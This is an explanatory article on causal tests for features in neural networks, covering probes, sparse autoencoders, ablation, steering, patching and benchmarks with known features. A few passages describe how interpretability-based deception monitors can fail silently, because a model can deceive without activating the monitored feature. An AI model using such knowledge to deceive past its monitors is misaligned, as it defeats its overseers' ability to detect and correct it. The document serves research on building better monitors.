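# Causal tests for identifying true features in neural networks, and why they are hard to design

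## Background on features and interventions

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training, often billions of them, rather than on rules written by a person. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how such a network produces its outputs. Researchers in the field often claim that some part of a network represents a concept, for example that one unit tracks whether a sentence is in French, or that a pattern of numbers marks a false statement. They usually base such a claim on which inputs make the part active. In a causal test, they also change the part while the network is running and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that every description of a part is a hypothesis until it has made good predictions about the network's behaviour,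 and that researchers have often treated their hypotheses as conclusions.

### Activations, directions and neurons

When a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. In a large language model, this list has hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the tests work.

Suppose a small network processes customer reviews and outputs a verdict (recommend the product or not) and a language tag (French or English). Its middle layer has two hidden units (neurons), so the activation for each review is a pair of numbers, or a point on a plane.

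| Review | Activation | Praise value | French value |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, praise | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| English, praise | (−1, 7) | 5 | −5 |
| French, complaint | (1, −7) | −5 | 5 |
| English, complaint | (−7, −1) | −5 | −5 |

The last two columns come from directions. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, here of length one. To find how far an activation points along it, multiply the matching entries and add the results. The praise direction is (0.6, 0.8), so French praise has the value 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. The French direction is (0.8, −0.6), which also gives 5. Suppose that the later layers do exactly this arithmetic: they recommend the product when the praise value is positive, and they tag the review as French when the French value is positive. Praise and French are then features of this network, properties of the input that it represents, each tied to a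 direction. (Researchers disagree about what more a "true" feature needs.)

A neuron is a special case of a direction. Neuron 1 corresponds to (1, 0), and its value is the first entry of the pair. That value is 7 for French praise, −7 for an English complaint, and close to zero for the other two reviews. Someone who looked only at the review with the highest value could equally well call it a praise neuron or a French neuron. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is usually called polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for layers where a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, because the architecture encourages features to line up with single entries only in those layers. In other layers, one could rotate the axes and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate without changing what the network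 computes.

### What a probe shows

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. The most common way to look for one is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The experimenter collects activations for inputs with known labels and fits weights w and an offset b so that the sign of w·h + b matches the label for each activation h. For the property "French", training on the four reviews could give w = (0.8, −0.6) and b = 0, which classifies all four correctly. If the probe also classified new reviews accurately, that would show that the layer contains information about language.

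An accurate probe would not show that the network uses the information. If we delete the language tag from the toy network and change nothing else, every activation stays the same, so the probe has the same weights and accuracy, but no later computation depends on the French value. Because a probe's only input is the activations, no probe result can distinguish the network that uses the feature from the one that doesn't.

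*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two other ways a probe can mislead. It may have picked up something correlated with the property, such as how common a word is instead of its part of speech. A probe with many parameters can also score well by fitting noise, which experimenters can catch by training the same probe on random labels and comparing the scores. That comparison is worth making, but it doesn't show what the network does after the probed layer.

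### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, so it can find only properties that somebody thought to look for. Examining a layer neuron by neuron doesn't require labels, but it could fail because, according to the superposition hypothesis, a network may store more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks, which they trained to pass five artificial features through two dimensions. When the features were present in most inputs, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 90 percent of inputs, the network stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, which causes what they call interference. Neighbouring corners are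 72 degrees apart, so a feature with the value 1 also registers as about 0.31 along each neighbour. As long as features rarely occur together, a nonlinear step can filter out much of this interference. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles. Researchers still dispute how far large models work this way.

If they do, the features are directions that no list of neurons contains. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find them. It rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

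Encoder: z = ReLU(Eh + b)

Decoder: ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c

Loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Training sets the matrix E, the offsets b and c, and the directions d₁ to dₙ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the n units is called a latent. Its encoder part determines when it fires and how strongly (the number zᵢ), and it then adds its decoder direction dᵢ, scaled by zᵢ, to the sum. There are usually many more latents than entries in h. Training minimizes a loss with a reconstruction term, which is the squared distance between the activation and its copy, and a sparsity term, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The constant λ sets the balance between them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an early application of the method to language models, fixes the length of each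 dᵢ at one. Otherwise training could reduce the sparsity term by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, without making the activity any sparser.

This loss does not depend on what the network does with h afterwards. For the toy network, consider two possible dictionaries of four latents each. Dictionary A contains the praise direction, the French direction and their opposites (needed because zᵢ cannot be negative). It rebuilds (7, 1) exactly as 5 times praise plus 5 times French, so its latent values add up to 10. Dictionary B contains one direction for each kind of review. Its "French praise" latent points along (7, 1) and rebuilds that activation exactly on its own, with a value of √50, or about 7.1. The sums are the same for the other three reviews. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, but B has the lower loss, even though the later layers use praise and language separately.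 The example is unfavourable to SAEs, which rely on features being absent most of the time, whereas here both are always present. It still shows that a low loss does not guarantee a correct account of the computation.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, replacing the reconstruction term in the training loss with one that compares the model's output probabilities with and without the SAE in place. For about the same damage to the model's predictions, a standard SAE needed 69 active latents per token (a word or piece of a word), and the modified one needed 28. This suggests that much of the standard dictionary represents details that barely affect the output. However, the modified SAE's latents are not necessarily true features. Activations in later layers differed more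 from the original ones than they did with the standard SAE, so the model may have reached similar outputs through different computations.

A latent, like a neuron or a probe's direction, is therefore only a candidate feature.

### Three interventions

To find out whether the network uses a candidate, the experimenter has to intervene by changing the activation partway through a run and letting the rest of the computation proceed as usual. There are three common ways to do this. Each example below starts from the French praise review, with activation (7, 1) and both values at 5.

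**Ablation** removes the candidate by setting its value to zero or to its average over many inputs. Ablating the praise direction means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it: (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3). The praise value is now 0, so the verdict is undecided, and the French value is still 5. Ablating neuron 1 instead gives (0, 1). The praise value falls to 0.8, which is still positive, while the French value falls to −0.6. The network still recommends the product but now tags the review as English, which counts against calling neuron 1 the praise neuron. In a small language model, Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on apostrophes. The main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token, as expected if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's".

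**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations of inputs that have the property and subtract the average of those that lack it. In the toy network, the praise reviews average (3, 4) and the complaints (−3, −4), so the difference is (6, 8), which is ten times the praise direction. Subtracting it once from (7, 1) gives (1, −7), exactly the activation of a French complaint. Subtracting it five times gives (−23, −39). The verdict is still negative, but this activation is off-distribution, since none of the reviews produces anything like it. In a real network, the later layers may respond to such an activation in ways unrelated to the feature.

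**An interchange intervention**, also called patching, takes the new value from another input, the source. Suppose the source is the English complaint, which has activation (−7, −1) and praise value −5. Replacing the original praise value of 5 with −5 while keeping the French value changes the activation to (1, −7), which flips the verdict and leaves the tag French. Exchanging neuron 1 instead gives (−7, 1), with a praise value of −3.4 and a French value of −6.2, so both outputs flip. Exchanging the whole activation also flips both outputs, but this doesn't test any particular feature, because everything after this layer then runs as it would for the source. The same method works for SAE latents if, for each chosen latent, we add its decoder direction multiplied by its value on the source minus its value on the original input.

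The choice of source limits what the experimenter can learn. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is". This can locate what distinguishes Rome from Paris, but not what carries the information that the answer is a city, because both inputs share that information.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used patching to check probes in an image model they had trained to count shapes. The model has a separate activation for each small patch of the image. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contained shapes recovered the total count with over 90 percent accuracy, but swapping those activations between images with different counts did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but swapping the activations did change the answer. Huang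 and Chang tentatively suggest that by the final layers the count has already moved to a separate summary activation that determines the output. They tested only 20 pairs of artificial images on one trained model. This is too few to estimate how common such mismatches are, but it shows that they occur in trained networks, in both directions.

### The flip test

In a "flip test" (a descriptive name, not a standard term), the experimenter changes one feature's value inside the network and checks that the output becomes what the new value implies, with everything else unchanged. This kind of experiment tests a claim about a feature most directly. It is a stricter test than ablation because many kinds of damage can make a network worse at a task, but far fewer will make it give one particular other answer.

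The test has three parts. The first is that the expected change must occur, so reversing the praise value must reverse the verdict. Another, called isolation, is that unrelated behaviour must not change. In the toy network, exchanging neuron 1 reverses the verdict but fails isolation because it also flips the language tag. An experimenter who recorded only the verdict would have wrongly concluded that neuron 1 is a praise neuron.

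Finally, the experimenter has to state the prediction before running the test. A layer has endlessly many directions, and the experimenter can also choose the layer, the strength of the change and the output to measure, so some combination will produce an effect that looks meaningful afterwards. The experimenter should also define in advance what would count as a failure of the intervention itself. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a test of whether a signal that predicts a language model's final answer, while the model is still reasoning, also controls that answer. The plan was to steer the model using the probe that reads this signal, at a strength chosen on separate data, and to check that the steering worked at all. The check failed, so under the rule set in advance the result was "uninterpretable" and supported no causal conclusion in either direction. Without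 the rule, it would have been easy to present the failure as evidence that the model does not use the signal.

Mistakes about features matter most when somebody builds on them. Suppose a developer sets an alarm to go off whenever a "deception" feature is high, but the model does not use that feature when it deceives. The alarm may do well in testing because the feature and the behaviour occur together on the test inputs. On other inputs the model can deceive while the feature stays low, and the alarm will not go off. Barez and colleagues warn that monitors built on SAE latents fail silently in such cases. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a language model that they had instructed to judge factual statements incorrectly. Among the latents most closely aligned with the probe, they ablated those to which the model's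 answer was also sensitive, and up to 27 percent of its true-or-false answers flipped. Ablating equally large sets of the remaining aligned latents changed the probe's reading the most but flipped only about 6 percent of the answers, compared with 1 percent for random latents. Much of what this probe measured therefore had little influence on the model's answers. Sharkey and colleagues accept an alarm based on a merely correlated feature if the correlation carries over to the inputs that the model will receive in use. But the developer has to establish that separately, and ablating a feature that the model does not use to deceive will not stop the deception.

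## What would make a feature true

Before experimenters can test whether a candidate is a true feature, they have to decide what "true" means. In the toy review network, praise and French are easy cases, but the "French praise" latent from Dictionary B is harder. A person can name what it responds to, and it passes a steering test. Its vector is (7, 1), and adding twice that vector to the English complaint at (−7, −1) gives (7, 1). The network then recommends the product and tags the review as French, as we would expect from the latent's name. But no later computation uses "French praise" as a single quantity.

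### Rival standards

The most intuitive standard is that a feature is a concept a person can name, such as "French praise". Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic thought this too narrow, because a network may rely on a property for which people have no word yet. They preferred to call a property a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. The idea follows from superposition, because if features share neurons only when a network has too few neurons, a large enough network should separate them. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because testing it requires training a larger network, which may solve the task differently from the one under study.

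An SAE in effect applies another standard, under which a feature is a pattern that recurs in the activations over some dataset. "French praise" also does well by this standard. Critics of SAEs usually want a feature to be a property of the model's weights instead. For them, a direction counts if earlier weights write to it (they set the activation's value along it) and later weights read from it (their output depends on that value). In the toy network, only "praise" and "French" pass this test.

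Finally, one can ask only whether a candidate is useful. Someone who only wants to count favourable French reviews, for example, can use the "French praise" latent without deciding whether it is a true feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took roughly this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), which described a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific safety problems, with empirical feedback as the measure of progress. Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing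 out their reasoning, which makes monitoring their internals more urgent. Neither team needs to deny that true features exist.

### Features of the data and features of the model

Interpretability researchers have used two thought experiments to show that a pattern in the data need not correspond to a property of the weights.

In the first example, developers train a language model on a large collection of text from which they have removed Wikipedia. Somebody else then trains an SAE on the model's activations, using text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE will probably acquire latents for Wikipedia's citation syntax and its detached, encyclopedic tone, because these patterns recur and a dedicated latent lowers the loss. But the model's training data contained no Wikipedia articles, so nothing in training would have led it to reserve a direction for either pattern. The latents describe the activations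 that Wikipedia text produces in a model trained on other text. The problem here is extra features; an SAE can't be faulted for missing features that its own data never activate. Training the SAE on the model's own training data would reduce the problem but not remove it. The model is more likely to use a pattern that is common in its training text, but it may still handle that pattern as a combination of other features.

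In the second case, a developer builds a deception alarm that could fail outside testing. A language model plays strategy games such as Risk, and an SAE trained on those games has a latent that fires whenever the model deceives an opponent. The developer labels the latent "strategic deception" and builds the alarm on it. But the deceptive moves come from a power-dynamics feature and a few others active in these games, and the resulting activations happen to cluster around one direction. In a business negotiation, the power-dynamics feature could lead to deception alongside different features. The activations would then lie in a different direction, so the alarm could miss the deception. A developer who knew about the power-dynamics feature could have built an alarm that generalises better.

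Both cases are hypothetical, so they aren't evidence of how often SAEs behave this way. But they suggest a challenge for anyone who believes that SAE latents are features of the model. Somebody is given five latents from a real SAE and five made-up directions with similar statistical properties, and has to tell the two sets apart. This person may inspect the model's weights and run the model on an individual prompt, but may not use the dataset. The challenge would be easy in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, because the weights point to the corners of the pentagon.

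One possible approach for language models relies on how superposition works. A network that stores many overlapping features needs to filter out interference, so it should react differently to a push along one of its own feature directions than to a push in an arbitrary direction. Early experiments suggest that models do react unusually to SAE latents. This is encouraging, but it might not be enough to pass the challenge, because a sum of two real features could also provoke an unusual reaction, as "French praise" does in the toy network.

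### One activation with two descriptions

Looking at the weights does not guarantee a single list of features either, because different parts of a network can use the same activation in different ways.

Suppose a layer represents animals by two attributes, with size along (1, 0) and furriness along (0, 1). A bear has the activation (0.8, 0.6). One circuit (a group of weights that together carry out some step) warns people with allergies, and it reads the furriness value, 0.6. Another circuit stores facts about bears. It reads the activation's value along the bear direction (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Both furriness and bear are quantities that the network uses. But a dictionary that assigns each its proper value would produce

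1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2),

which is twice the actual activation. The bear term already accounts for all of it, and so do the two attribute terms.

The full version of this counterexample has a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes. Each animal has its own direction, and some circuits look up facts by animal while others respond to attributes, including attributes that also apply to houses or economies. One can write the activation as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes, but including both, with the values that the circuits receive, gives twice the activation. Halving all the values would correct the total but misdescribe the circuits. The circuit for bear facts would then appear to get half its input from the bear latent and the other half from various attributes.

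One objection is that such a network has no real concept of a bear. "Bear" would just be a bundle of attributes that tend to occur together, and the network could not distinguish a rabbit from a bear with all the attributes of a rabbit. The reply is that some circuits respond to exactly this bundle, and describing them in terms of attributes takes fifty connections where one would do. Researchers stopped describing networks neuron by neuron for the same reason. The reply seems right, since there are circuits that respond to "bear" but none that respond to "French praise".

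 By the weights standard, then, a direction counts as a feature only in relation to some computation that reads it.

This complicates the flip test. If an experimenter replaces "bear" with "mouse", size, furriness and the allergy warning have to change too. A test that required everything else to stay fixed would reject a feature that the network uses. The claim under test therefore has to name the computation or output that the feature is supposed to affect. Some researchers would go further and start from the weights. They would first break the network into simple circuits, then see which directions each circuit reads from and writes to.

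### Features and units of computation

Researchers sometimes define features more ambitiously, as the basic units of the algorithm that a network runs. Finding them would be like recovering a program's variables from its compiled code. Work on a small network that does modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number) shows how hard this is.

The network represents its inputs as sines and cosines, and researchers first concluded that its middle layer multiplies these together. They checked this on every possible input but could not say how the layer did it. A later hypothesis was that the neurons approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4, whose difference is exactly xy. Further analysis suggested instead that the layer approximates a trigonometric integral that equals the required value. So even though the network was small enough to check exhaustively,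 researchers had a good description of what the layer computed long before they knew what its neurons contributed.

It may be better to think of features as lying on a spectrum. At one end, each "feature" is a single memorised input. In the middle, features sort inputs into cases, as Dictionary B does with its four kinds of review. At the other end, features are the actual units of computation. Cases can be useful even when they aren't units of computation. If someone confirms that the toy network treats all reviews of one kind alike, four tests cover its behaviour, and software testers often work this way. Cases are less useful for new combinations of values. Dictionary B has no case that matches an activation with a praise value of 5 and a French value of 0, whereas the two-variable account predicts a recommendation and an undecided tag.

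Much practical work defines a feature more loosely, as a notable property of the input whose representation one can manipulate to change behaviour in a sensible way. A flip test can help show that something is a feature in this sense, but it cannot by itself show that the feature is a basic unit.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

If SAEs recovered a unique set of true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Their two SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Since latents come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose matched them one-to-one across the two SAEs, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two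 vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They did this separately for encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

The two SAEs shared only 42 percent of their latents. For larger SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list of the features the model uses.

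Braun and colleagues had earlier reported that their SAE training was robust to a change of random seed. The type and size of the SAE probably explain much of the difference between their result and that of Paulo and Belrose. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs with a ReLU encoder and a sparsity penalty than between TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latent values for each activation. They also found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew.

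Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in no more than 5 percent. With more training, the unstable share levelled off at around 8 percent. In ReLU SAEs of similar sparsity, 81 percent of latents were stable and only 0.3 percent unstable, but these SAEs reconstructed the activations less well.

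The unstable latents mattered little individually. Removing them damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. But together, they covered similar subspaces from run to run, as one would expect if the SAEs found the same plane and drew different axes on it. In that case, the plane may be real even though the choice of axes is an accident of training.

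Two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well and still learn different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one setup on Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 29 percent of its latents had a close match in the reference. For an SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the figure was 2 percent.

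There is also a theoretical reason for runs to disagree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. In the bear example, if the dictionary contains size, furriness and bear, (0.8, 0.6) can be encoded as either one unit of bear or a mixture of size and furriness. The paper treats agreement between runs as a prerequisite for finding any ground truth, because two runs that contradict each other cannot both be right.

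Agreement between SAEs still does not establish that a feature is true. Two SAEs with the same loss and the same data can be wrong in the same way, and in the toy network both could learn Dictionary B. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a useful control on a GPT-2 with random weights, where the share of stable features collapsed. Stability therefore reflects something the model learned, but that could be a recurring combination of features rather than a variable that later layers use.

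### What evidence can pin down

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question to state these problems precisely. Its running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | One can decode refusal from the layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
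| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusal) |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have caused refusal? | That change would have worked on that run | Whether it would work on other inputs |

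Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as especially hard to verify. Networks are easier to study than patients in that an experimenter can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. This answers a narrow question about that particular change, but the experimenter still has to decide what to hold fixed, and Joshi and colleagues leave open when such patching gives the right counterfactual answer.

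Evidence from the right rung may still fit several hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot separate an equivalence class. Suppose an experimenter pushes the toy network's activations along various directions and records only the verdict. Every direction except the French one and its opposite has some praise component, so a strong enough push along any other direction can flip the verdict. The experiment therefore removes only the French line from the equivalence class and leaves every other direction in it.

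If the experimenter also requires that the language tag never change, no matter how strong the push, only the praise direction and its opposite qualify. If the network also has a third neuron that later layers ignore, the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 5) have identical effects on the output, so no measurement of the output can distinguish them. To choose between them, the experimenter would need other evidence, such as which directions the earlier weights write to.

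Claims about "the" feature for a concept often go beyond this. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had established. That count depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" to rungs, and some authors may use those verbs loosely.

Joshi and colleagues also challenge the pragmatic position. Its supporters choose proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the goal they care about. Success on a proxy is informative about the goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the proxy and fail elsewhere. For example, testing the deception alarm on more strategy games would not reveal the problem. A pragmatist can answer that we should also test the alarm in negotiations, which seems sufficient where such tests are possible. This answer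 is weakest for rare or novel situations, where a safety monitor matters most and nobody has test data.

### Matching the test to the standard

Each standard calls for its own kind of evidence, and a candidate can pass one test while failing another.

| Standard for a true feature | Suitable test | Evidence against the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A concept a person can name | Use a written description to predict activity on new inputs | The predictions fail |
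| A recurring pattern in the data | Retrain the SAE with other seeds and other data | No similar latent appears |
| Something a larger network would give its own neuron | Train larger networks and look for the neuron | It does not appear (though a still larger network might have it) |
| A direction that the weights write to and read from | Inspect the weights, and run a flip test on a named output | The output does not change as predicted, or unrelated outputs change too |
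| A basic unit of computation | Show how the proposed units produce the layer's result, and check this on as many inputs as possible | Another account explains the same results equally well |
| Whatever serves a practical goal | Compare it with simpler methods under realistic conditions | A simpler method does as well |

"French praise" passes the first two tests but fails the flip test when the experimenter changes praise and French separately. An experimenter needs a network whose features they already know from another source to check whether such a test gives correct answers.

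## Test models whose features are known

When a flip test rejects a candidate feature in an ordinary language model, either the candidate is false or the test is faulty, and we can't tell which from the result alone. To get models with known features, researchers plant features in the data, write the weights themselves, train a network to follow a chosen algorithm, or work out which properties matter in one narrow task. These methods give different kinds of certainty about the features.

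### Planted features in too few dimensions

Nobody has a list of the true features of text or images, so Elhage and colleagues generated artificial data for the toy models that produced the pentagon. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each planted feature. A feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

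Hidden layer: h = Wx

Output: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Loss: Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over all inputs

Column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ that represents feature i. The output layer uses the same directions to recover the features, and negative offsets b let the ReLU remove small amounts of interference. The importance Iᵢ is the weight given to errors on feature i in the loss.

An experimenter can read the feature directions off W and work out the right result of a test in advance. Suppose five directions of length 1.2 form a pentagon and every offset is −0.445. An input with only feature 1 present, at value 1, has the activation W₁. Output 1 is then 1.44 − 0.445, or about 1. The two neighbouring outputs are 1.44 × 0.309 − 0.445, or about 0, and the ReLU sets the other two negative values to 0. Subtracting W₁ and adding W₂ should therefore turn output 1 off and output 2 on, so a flip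 test that rejects W₂ is wrong. The experimenter can also check whether a test accepts a false candidate. For example, a vector of the same length pointing halfway between W₁ and W₂ raises outputs 1 and 2 to 0.72 each, so a test that includes isolation should reject it.

The model also provides known answers for tests on weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) points out that the network uses a column of W only when the matching feature is present, so ablating the columns of absent features should barely change the output.

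However, a planted feature is not always a feature of the trained network. The two-dimensional network kept only two of its five features when the features were present in most inputs. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), all features are equally important, but the network may still drop some while packing the others into overlapping directions. A test that finds no effect for a dropped feature is correct. The experimenter can avoid counting that result as an error by checking the length of each feature's column, which is close to zero if the feature was dropped.

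Some researchers generate activations directly, without a network, by summing planted directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this on a large scale in *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature ("golden retriever") can occur only with its parent ("dog"). They scored how well each SAE latent detected its closest planted feature using F1, which is 1 if the latent fires exactly when the feature is present. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88, while probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The SAE type that reconstructed the activations best matched the planted features poorly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme case with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three types of SAE accounted for 67 to 73 percent of the variance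 in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data.

Such experiments can show that a method proposes false candidates, but they can't test an intervention, because no later layer takes the activations as input.

### Programs written into the weights

Toy models store features but compute very little with them. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Every layer reads from and writes to a shared activation, the residual stream.

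One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It first creates a variable is_x, which is 1 for an "x" and 0 for anything else, and then averages it over the positions up to the current one. For the input "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations.
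2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation separately, into an MLP block if the operation works on single positions and into an attention block if it combines several.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

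Of the compiled example's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the output. This makes the flip test exact. If the experimenter changes is_x from 0 to 1 at the second position, the output must become 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4.

In this example, the input dimension that marks the letter "x" is still in the residual stream after the MLP layer has computed is_x. Both dimensions identify the letter perfectly, so a probe could use either. But the attention layer averages only is_x, so changing the input dimension at this point has no effect on the output. A causal test applied here should therefore accept is_x and reject the input dimension.

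Lindner and colleagues describe their compiled models as "not necessarily realistic". The separate dimensions remove superposition, a large part of what makes real models hard to interpret. The weights are also unusually simple. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover programs from compiled weights, which nobody can do for an ordinary language model. It reproduced more than 30 percent of the programs exactly, and over 70 percent of its programs did the same thing as the original.

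To make the compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that maps the residual stream into fewer dimensions, using a loss that preserves the original computation. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and put less important ones in superposition, as the toy models did.

InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is a collection of 86 programs with matching transformers, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). Its makers train the transformers with strict interchange intervention training. They assign each program variable to a part of the network. During training, they replace a variable's value with its value from a second input and note what the program then outputs. They make the same exchange in the assigned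 part of the network and adjust the weights until the network's output matches the program's. The method is "strict" because it also trains the network not to react to exchanges in parts that have no assigned variable.

The resulting weights should look more like those of an ordinary trained network, but the answer is less certain than in Tracr, because it holds only as far as the training succeeded and for inputs like those used in training. Testing these networks with interchange interventions is also somewhat circular. The networks learned to pass such interventions, so they may make tests based on them look more reliable than they are on other networks.

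### Designed data and artificial grammars

Designing a dataset is much easier than designing a set of weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network's features are known. Even a network that makes no mistakes may not use every property that the experimenter chose to determine the label. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, and a network reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An experimenter who assumed that the network used both would have wrongly failed a test that found no effect for the central objects.

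Their remedy was to set the weights by hand as well. One of their networks names the most common colour in an image. To recognise a colour with the red, green and blue values (R, G, B), it computes

C = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2),

where each I is 1 if the pixel has exactly the right value and 0 otherwise. C is therefore 1 only when all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Zhang and colleagues could even add units that disturb the count whenever an unfamiliar colour appears, to imitate how trained networks behave on inputs unlike their training data. Their ground truth concerns pixels, though, and they used it to judge methods that rank parts of the input. Someone who tests internal directions can copy the approach but not the benchmark.

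Artificial grammars are a middle case, because a network can hardly produce valid sentences without keeping track of certain quantities. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on nested brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. More than 99 percent of the strings the models generated were valid. In the arithmetic language, operators come before the numbers they apply to, so a network has to track how many expressions are still missing. A two-place operator raises this count by one, and a digit lowers it by one.

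SAEs trained on the first layer's output had a latent that fires exactly when one more expression is needed. Menon and colleagues gave the model unfinished sequences and clamped the latent to zero, to its largest value or to the negative of that value. In their four examples, the sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced exactly that many under every setting. Clamping a latent for adjectives in the English fragment also had essentially no visible effect. Menon and colleagues concluded that these latents correlate with the grammar but do not have the expected causal role. Another possibility is that the model stores the count in several places and the others compensated, but under either explanation the model does not rely on this latent alone to count.

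They then added a term to the SAE's loss that rewards causal effects. If l₁ and l₂ are the latent values for two similar tokens and g computes the model's output from them, the term measures the difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂).

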